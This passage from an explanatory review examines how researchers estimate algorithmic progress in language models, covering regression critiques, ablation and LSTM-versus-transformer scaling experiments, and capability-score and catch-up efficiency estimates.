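| Only models that saw the training text but not the test text | 5.7 (1.7 to 12.6) |
| Adding a term for vocabulary size | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Adding a loss floor | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Allowing for correlation between models from the same paper | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |

Leakage therefore does not seem to drive the result. A subtler problem is how closely the training text resembles the test. In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, developers of a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix while keeping its size fixed. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59, which is the drop from 2.11 to 1.72 nats in the example above. On the fitted curve, where loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, a drop that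 size would take about 60 times the compute. Some of the gain would carry over to other tasks, but some comes from training on Wikipedia before testing on Wikipedia.

Changes in how models are tested have also lowered reported perplexity. Switching from whole words to parts of words cut one LSTM's perplexity by about 30 per cent, and undoing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 cut GPT-2's by about 10 per cent. In the fitted model, a year of algorithmic progress also cuts perplexity by about 10 per cent. Ho and colleagues argue that testing practice cannot plausibly have improved perplexity by that much every year, and this seems right for the long trend. But a one-time change as large as the LSTM's, equal to about three years of progress, could distort the trend if most developers made it at about the same time. Newer models also read longer stretches of text at once, which lowers perplexity.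 By a rough calculation, this effect could be 10 to 60 per cent as large as that of algorithmic progress.

None of these checks adjusts for unequal tuning. If developers in 2014 tuned their models less thoroughly than developers in 2022, the fit attributes the difference to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues trained new LSTMs on a large collection of web text and found that they did materially better without dropout, the customary practice of switching off random parts of the network during training. Dropout made sense for the small datasets that the original developers had, but their published scores may understate how well LSTMs could perform with the data and tuning that newer models get.

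### Compute that rises with the date

Developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets during the same years, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. The yearly terms for parameters and for data are not statistically significant separately. When one is high in a resample of the dataset, the other is low, and only their combined effect is reliably positive. In the preprint, refitting the formula without transformers gave a central estimate of 8.8 months for the doubling time, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that methods got worse.

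Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a related problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. But some are ahead of others, and developers probably choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. The fit therefore attributes the effect of a developer's lead to whatever variables correlate with it.

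The direction of the error depends on how the quality of developers' methods correlates with the amount of data they use. If leading developers also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the gain from their methods to data, and measured algorithmic progress comes out too low. If good methods instead let developers lead with modest data, heavy data users tend to have worse methods, so extra data looks less useful than it is and measured progress comes out too high. Whitfill considers both cases plausible and proves that, under mild assumptions, the sign of the error depends only on this correlation.

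Whitfill simulated the effect with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and an assumed true growth rate of 45 per cent a year, about half of what the preprint had found. The regression estimated 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and quality of method was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. In the second case, it would estimate a true doubling time of about 18 months as 9 months, close to the preprint's result. Whitfill warned that the sizes of these errors depend on the assumed differences between developers and should not be taken too seriously.

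The claim that progress might be much slower comes from comparing the preprint's estimate of β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments that hold the method fixed. The growth rate is the yearly fall divided by β, so using 0.37 makes progress about nine times slower. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about an order of magnitude, which applies to the growth rate. The doubling time would rise from 7.5 months to about 5.6 years, and the gain from 2014 to 2023 would fall from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, not to about 2,000-fold.

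Whitfill presented the factor of nine as a first pass and noted that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The algebra in the note shows that selection cannot be the whole explanation. In Whitfill's simplified version of the formula, the total yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss is β times the growth rate of data, plus the yearly fall due to better methods. Selection can change how this total is divided between the two parts, but not the total. With β at 0.37 instead of 0.04, the part left for better methods is 0.036 − 0.33 × (growth rate of data). This is negative if training texts grew by more than about 11 per cent a year, and they grew far faster. Methods would then have become worse between 2012 and 2023, which is implausible.

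Something else must account for much of the gap. Ho and colleagues suggested that one cause was the range of scales in their data, because about 80 per cent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where steep and flat scaling curves have similar slopes. Leaving out the loss floor may also contribute, since this tends to lower the fitted exponent. The factor of nine is therefore not a corrected estimate. Selection remains a source of error that could easily double or halve the measured rate.

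Anson Ho, the study's lead author, responded to Whitfill's argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that developers are clearly not all equally good at any one time. He still held that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, mainly because estimates from different methods agree. He also pointed to a recent small OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

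The agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because nearly all of them use published results and share the problem that Whitfill described. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. It includes training after the main run on text, which the 2024 study left out, so it cannot be compared directly with that study's rate of about 3-fold a year. In later work, Ho and colleagues replaced perplexity with a general capability score. This removes the dependence on Wikipedia text, but the estimates still rely on models that developers chose to build. Whitfill recommended experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each method gets, and Gundlach and colleagues have since run some at small scale.

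## Do the gains hold at every scale of training?

Ho and colleagues fitted their rates on the assumption that better methods multiply a developer's effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models. They tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, but their small-scale experiments accounted for less than 100-fold. They concluded that the benefit of a few inventions grows with compute, so developers keep measuring new gains from old inventions as they scale up training.

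Gundlach and colleagues have changed their totals since they first posted the paper in November 2025. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, they still accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but in a later revision the figure is 3,360-fold.

### Reverting one component at a time

An ablation removes one part of a system, or restores an older version of it, to measure how much that part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text. They replaced one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that every variant could reach. That is a perplexity of about 200, so these were very weak models.

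| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
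| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Each change to the transformer gave a gain below 2, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule at once. The individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. When the step from the LSTM to the transformer is included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9.

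They explain the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing old and new engines in a modern car exaggerates how much engines have improved. If they are right, adding up the reported gains of separate inventions, as many informal estimates do, exaggerates total progress.

From fitted scaling curves, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.33-fold for the later components and 7.9-fold for the whole step from the LSTM. From individual training runs, they got 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold. The total is small either way. They took three further gains from other papers: up to 2-fold for mixture-of-experts, in which only a few of a network's many sub-networks run for each token; about 3-fold for better training text; and about 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Multiplied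 by 7.9, these give about 76-fold.

### Growing LSTMs and transformers side by side

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size, with learned gates that control what it adds and discards. A transformer replaces this memory with attention, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in its window, with more weight on the relevant ones.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at eight widths, which gave transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11.2 million. They gave each model 40 tokens of text per parameter, twice the Chinchilla rule, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They then took the lowest loss at each amount of compute, subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to each kind of network. The gap between the two curves widened as the loss fell:

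| Where they compared the two networks | Gain, first version | Gain, revision |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 nats (3.4 above the floor) | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 nats (2.5 above the floor) | 26 | 29 |
| Largest training runs of 2017, by extrapolation | 91 | about 77 |

The Retro transformer had nearly the same slope as the modern one, and the gap between Adam (a close relative of AdamW) and SGD also stayed roughly constant. So in these experiments, the gain from changing the architecture depended on scale, while the later refinements improved efficiency by roughly the same factor at every scale.

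Some outside evidence supports the extrapolated figure. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP and the base transformer took 3.3 × 10^18, a ratio of about 23. A larger transformer matched a group of older models with about one-fiftieth of their compute. Sanderson and colleagues settled on a gain of 20 to 50 times, a little below 77, at scales of around 10^19 FLOP.

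Gundlach and colleagues also compared their result with a 60-fold gain that they attributed to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at less than 10-fold. The 60-fold figure is much closer to the 61-fold gain in translation that Hernandez and Brown calculated.

The reason the transformer's slope is steeper is less clear. Sanderson and colleagues stress that a transformer processes all the tokens in its window at once, while an LSTM processes them in order. That makes training faster on large clusters of chips but doesn't change the FLOP count, so it cannot by itself explain a gain measured in FLOP.

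### How one invention produces a yearly rate

Suppose that the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute for both methods, with an exponent a for the old one and a larger exponent b for the new one:

old: excess loss = k × C_old^(−a)

new: excess loss = m × C_new^(−b)

Here k and m are constants. To find the compute-equivalent gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the new method's compute:

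C_new = constant × C_old^(a/b)

gain = C_old / C_new = constant × C_old^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, 1 − a/b is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.094 for the transformer. Given their gains of 7.9 and 29, the LSTM's exponent is about 0.067, so 1 − a/b is about 0.3.

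The compute of leading training runs has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Raised to the power 0.3, that is 1.5, so measured efficiency rises about 1.5-fold a year, or about 30-fold over eight years, even without new algorithms. An analyst who saw only the results would report algorithmic progress with a doubling time of about 20 months.

The rate depends on which method's compute follows the 4.1-fold trend. The formula above assumes it is the old method's, but real budgets went to transformers, the new method. In terms of the new method's compute, the exponent becomes b/a − 1, or about 0.4, which gives a rise of 1.7 to 1.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues reported 63 per cent a year, which lies between the rates from the two calculations.

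This effect may not have inflated the estimate by Ho and colleagues, because their regression already controls for model size and training text. A reader pointed this out in the discussion of Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that presents the 8-month doubling time as mostly an artifact. After 2018 the data include models of many sizes from many years, so if later models of the same size were no better, the regression should find no progress. This is right in principle, but the preferred formula gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. If transformers improve faster with scale, a shared exponent is too flat for them, and large transformers do better than the formula predicts from their size. The regression then attributes the difference to their date, because the largest transformers are also the latest. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with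 different exponents, which fitted about equally well, so their data cannot show which formula is right.

### Dividing compute between model size and text

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide training compute between model size and text. Compute (C) is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of any increase go to parameters, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times the compute trains a model about 29 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that N and D should grow equally, so the same developer would train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

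Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out the embedding table (which turns tokens into numbers), and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of each run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this mistake rather than measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and worked out the loss a developer would get by following the 2020 rule. The two rules give about the same result near 10^20 FLOP. The 2020 rule makes models too large for their text far above that point and too small far below it. The gain from switching is therefore close to 1-fold there and grows as compute moves away from 10^20 FLOP in either direction. It stays under 10-fold for most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP. In the first version of the paper, it was 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 and nearly 10-fold by 2025.

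This saves compute for anyone who had followed the old rule, but it probably doesn't help explain the 22,000-fold figure. The regression behind that figure takes parameters (N) and text (D) as separate inputs. It already predicts a high loss for a model with a poor split between them, so the gain from a better split should appear in the N and D terms and leave the date term largely unaffected.

### Adding up the gains

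Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divided up the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale. They attribute 88 per cent of it to the two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and the move to the Chinchilla split. That corresponds to roughly 1,270-fold for those two changes and 2.6-fold for everything else. The 2.6 is about the product of the gains from later transformer components (1.33) and mixture-of-experts (2).

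A gap of about 6.5-fold remains between 3,360 and 22,000. In the first version it was about 3-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues suggested that better data, better tokenisers and many small inventions might account for it. The interval around the 22,000-fold estimate is so wide that the size of the gap means little, and the rough agreement between the totals is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

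The total also depends on which training runs count as the frontier. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put the largest runs of 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a figure they took from a long-run trend line through notable models. GPT-4, released that year, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.3, it would be about nine times as large at GPT-4's scale.

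The yearly rate also depends on the starting year. The total gain of 3,360-fold is about 2.1-fold a year when spread over the eleven years from 2012. Over the nine years that the 22,000-fold estimate covers, it is about 2.5-fold a year, closer to the 2.8-fold that an 8-month doubling time implies. The scaling experiments give no reason to prefer either starting year, because they use the LSTM as the reference throughout.

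### The rate depends on the reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues considered a hypothetical laboratory that trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but the same method. They asked how fast its algorithms would seem to improve when compared with different reference algorithms.

| Reference algorithm | Gain over the reference as compute grows | Apparent progress |
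|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Rises as a power of compute | 63 per cent a year |
| Transformer with the 2020 split | Falls until about 10^20 FLOP, then rises | Varies with scale |
| Transformer without mixture-of-experts | Stays at about 2 | None |

All three rows describe the same models, and every entry is correct for its reference. The differences follow from the formula. Against the ordinary transformer, a and b are equal, so the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The 63 per cent a year against the LSTM reflects how badly an LSTM would do with a modern amount of compute, and no developer plans to train one that way. A forecaster who wants to know what a better method will add to today's models should therefore measure against today's models.

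This claim is stronger than the usual warning that past progress may not continue. Progress relative to the LSTM could continue at 63 per cent a year indefinitely, with each year's models no better than the previous year's method at the same compute.

### Small models and a long extrapolation

The most obvious weakness is that the conclusions extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Anson Ho pointed out in Epoch AI's newsletter that the scaling runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Over such a wide range, a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the estimated gain. From 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP, an exponent of 0.3 multiplies the gain by about 32, one of 0.25 by 18, and one of 0.35 by 56. Ho added that the scale dependence might itself change with scale, in which case the straight line on the graph would bend.

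The transformer's exponent has some independent support. Porian and colleagues, using the same tokeniser and similar text, had found values of 0.092 to 0.106. The Chinchilla study found 0.154 with a different tokeniser and different data. But the growth of the gain depends only on the ratio of the transformer's exponent to the LSTM's, so data that steepened both curves by the same factor would not affect it. The LSTM's exponent has no comparable check, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale.

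### Could a better LSTM close the gap?

Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM and scaled it up by making it wider. They kept one layer because a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs had found that one layer worked best at 10 million parameters, and because two layers did noticeably worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. They gave both networks the same tuning effort and trained the LSTM without dropout, which lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats in one comparison.

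Still, equal effort in one study does not make up for the years researchers have spent learning how to scale transformers, when few have done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues conceded that better settings at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that searching for them at large sizes would be too expensive. They cited the precedent of SGD, which researchers long thought was much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made the difference very small. Gundlach and colleagues also left out LSTM variants from after 2018.

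A short context window probably also hurt the transformer, which read only 128 tokens at a time, far fewer than modern models do. Direct access to distant words is one of the main advantages of attention, so a longer window might have widened the gap, though it would also have increased the compute needed for each transformer run.

Transformers seem to improve relative to LSTMs as compute increases, though the size of the improvement is less certain. Sanderson and colleagues cite an earlier study on speech data, which found that LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale but lost that advantage as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues found transformers ahead from the start, with a lead that grew with compute.

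### Mixture-of-experts and better data

Gundlach and colleagues took the 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts from published comparisons and treated it as a fixed multiplier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses the first version of their paper, cites two later scaling studies that suggest the gain is larger and grows with compute. One estimated about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other about 20-fold at only 10^20. These estimates can't both be right for the same comparison, but neither supports a constant 2-fold gain. Sanderson and colleagues also estimated a gain of about 7-fold, from an experiment that held compute fixed.

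A larger figure would strengthen the case for scale dependence and shrink the unexplained part. If the 7-fold figure held at the scale of 2023, the total would rise from 3,360 to almost 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would account for more than nine-tenths of it on a log scale. In the revision, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling mixture-of-experts may depend on compute, but say these fall outside the years they studied.

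Better training text is a bigger omission. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it because perplexity depends on the test text, which makes datasets hard to compare. They cite a large study that claimed a 10-fold efficiency gain for its best dataset, though most of the common web datasets in it were within a factor of three of one another.

Ho thinks data may account for much of the progress that analysts have credited to algorithms. One of his examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the BERT language model for about 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which must be trained first. Ho also noted that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence cannot explain that, because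 it only has an effect when training compute grows.

This explanation fits his own 2024 study less well, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found rapid progress. Byrnes adds that better data probably improves benchmark scores more than it improves perplexity on a fixed text. Data may therefore explain much of the recent progress on benchmarks without explaining most of the 22,000-fold estimate, which is based on perplexity.

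Data filtering may also lose its value at scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. A gain measured on small models would then overstate the benefit for large ones, whereas for the transformer it would understate it.

### Progress with compute held constant

If scale produces much of the measured gain, progress should look slower when compute is held constant. Forethought calculated how much slower, using the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so progress at that scale after 2017 was much slower still.

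Gundlach and colleagues reported only 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP in the text of their first version. That is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gain they found from the transformer alone at a smaller scale, and the figure of 155 fits their curves better.

Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion less formally. He separated improvements to the learning algorithm from longer context windows, hardware-specific tuning, better data, and changes he thought efficiency could not capture, such as training models to reason at length. He guessed that improvements to the learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, had raised efficiency perhaps 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He got this figure by allowing 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5-fold for the components in the ablations, and 2-fold for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues had not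 examined.

A commenter objected that the ablations covered six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and that one they left out, an optimiser called Muon, alone gave about a 2-fold gain. Someone replied on behalf of the paper's researchers that Muon and many of the others came after mid-2023, when both their study and the one by Ho and colleagues end. The objection therefore matters more for Byrnes's guess, which runs to 2026, than for the researchers' total.

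Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, checked his account against nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with an estimated $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He attributed the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold), hardware-specific tuning (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. A split with more for algorithms and less for data would fit just as well.

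Sanderson and colleagues tested algorithmic improvements by training a small public language model, nanoGPT, at two sizes. The improvements they classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those they classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. This is consistent with some methods needing scale to help, but does not confirm it, because no compute-dependent method beat the baseline at either size.

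Scale-dependent methods are also hard to recognise early. Henry Josephson, a co-author of that study, argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements which help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Small experiments, including speed contests on small models, could therefore lead researchers to reject a method that would perform best with a thousand times the compute. These methods are much easier to recognise in large training runs. Forethought remarks that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM at today's scale by an obvious margin.

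The answer affects proposals to limit AI development. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that restricting chips would slow progress but not stop it, because compute-independent improvements would continue. Forethought's conclusion is more favourable to a cap on the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. If much of that fall came from growing compute budgets, a cap would stay effective for longer than the proposal assumes, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

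Forethought is more cautious about how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. The past rate at constant compute was slower than the headline figures, which suggests that progress would be slower. But larger training runs may have opened up new methods whose benefits nobody could have noticed at 10^18 FLOP, and past progress gives little indication of how many there are. The evidence also concerns pretraining loss, the loss on ordinary text before any further training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of the improvement in reasoning, works poorly below a certain scale, but knows of no study that measures its gain as a function of compute.

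## What do estimates based on capability scores find?

Loss is becoming a poor measure of leading language models. Their developers seldom publish it, and it does not reflect much of what now makes the models better. After pretraining, the main run on text, developers train a model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. This post-training can greatly improve a model's mathematics without improving its predictions of the next word in a Wikipedia article. Recent studies therefore use a capability score, a number that summarises a model's results on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers.

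A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to compare models of very different ability. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was clearly the better model. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a much easier 2019 test of what pronouns refer to.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

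In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues placed models and benchmarks on one scale, using a formula close to those that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the function from the vision formula that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

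Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that took both tests, so the sets of benchmarks that models took must overlap. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

The fit gave GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. On WinoGrande, the formula predicts scores of 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, it predicts 4 per cent and 50 per cent. The same gap in ability produces a 10-point difference in score on the easy test and a 46-point difference on the hard one.

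The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. One number cannot describe a model fully. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers had inflated the scores by training for well-known benchmarks. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicly report than on others, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

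### Separating methods from compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues related ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. Models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes have the same b, so the slope across such a family gives k. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of ability.

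Once k is known, b can be calculated for every model with a compute estimate. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant ability, that rise lowers ln(compute) by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, about 6 a year. By this estimate, better methods account for about 0.30 of the 0.55 units that ability gains each year. The other 0.25 would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, close to the 5-fold growth that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for leading language models.

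The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in compute per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The published range of 1 to 50 comes from the ends of these intervals. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute contributes less to ability, better methods must have contributed more, and each unit of that contribution is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

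They also estimated k from all the models with known compute, which gave a k of 0.22 and a rate between 2.7- and 3.5-fold a year. This k is probably too high, since later models had both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the benefit of the methods to compute. Adding the release date to the regression gave 20-fold a year. These estimates used the same data and differed only in how they divided the gains between compute and methods.

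All of these estimates attribute any gains that compute does not explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists attribute to productivity because capital and labour do not account for it. The estimates assume that better methods help equally at every scale, which the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues contradict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them, so ability stagnates once compute stops growing. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the rate of progress might differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, but had too few models to test this.

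### Comparing models directly

As a check, Ho and colleagues measured how quickly the compute used to reach a similar level of ability fell. They divided ability into bands 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band, and fitted a line through later models that set new records for low compute. In the ten bands with enough models, compute fell between 2-fold and 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold. The two highest estimates, 300-fold and 400-fold, come from overlapping bands, so they probably reflect some of the same models. Ho and colleagues considered this method less reliable than the formula.

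Comparing just two models can give a much worse estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of progress and compounding it for a year gives a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold. Ho and colleagues gave this example as a warning. The two companies were working at the same time with different methods, so the factor of five measures the gap between them and is weak evidence of how fast either was improving.

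### Catching up with a level already reached

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, uses direct comparison and reports much faster progress. Its author, Aaron Scher, distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement, due to better methods, in the best ability achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has reached it.

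Scher measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set thresholds at every fifth point from 5 to 65. For each threshold he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. At the median slope, the compute needed fell 16-fold per year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights he chose by judgement, gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

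Most of the difference between the average and the median comes from one threshold. At 45 points, the fitted fall in compute is about 30,000-fold a year. Without that threshold, the average is about 25-fold with the same weights. Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, was the first model to reach 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and LLaMA 3.1-405B, which also used very heavy compute, drove the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median was less sensitive to the change, staying at 16-fold while the average fell to 44-fold.

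Other problems affect both. The method selects the lowest compute estimate, so underestimates set records, while overestimates usually have no effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold because of a few wrong entries, which Scher corrected. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is also the starting point for the thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lacked compute estimates or scores. The lines for the lowest thresholds therefore probably start too high and fall too steeply.

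Overall, Scher estimated that catch-up would run at about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. From his estimate, Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A critic of the method forecast 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. They disagreed more about what to call the fall than about its size.

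### Why catch-up runs faster

A developer who is catching up can distill a model that already has the ability. This lowers the measured compute, because studies of this kind count only the new model's compute. In his Epoch AI review of the evidence, Ho explained that this gain does not extend to the frontier. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can produce a similar model with less compute, but it cannot produce a better model with the same 10^25 FLOP, because no stronger model exists to learn from.

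Later developers can also copy published methods, and they know that the goal is achievable. The first model to reach a given capability level may have used more compute than it needed, as Grok 3 did, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, or their training data may have included some of the questions.

Because of these effects, whether to count distilled models depends on the question being asked. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because they wanted to know what compute achieves in the final training run. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because developers often do not say whether they used distillation. Including the known distilled models lowered Ho and colleagues' estimate only from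 about 6-fold to 5-fold.

Some of the saving in training compute is offset by a higher cost of use. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23, an 11-fold fall that is equal to about 47-fold a year. The newer model scored higher, but it reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens of output on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. Without post-training, the two models had similar scores on another set of tests, so the training saving was probably real, but a measurement that counts only training FLOP misses the higher cost of use.

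Frontier progress could be the faster of the two if extra compute improves the largest models less and less, because matching even a small improvement in methods would then take an enormous amount of compute.

### Progress measured by the length of tasks

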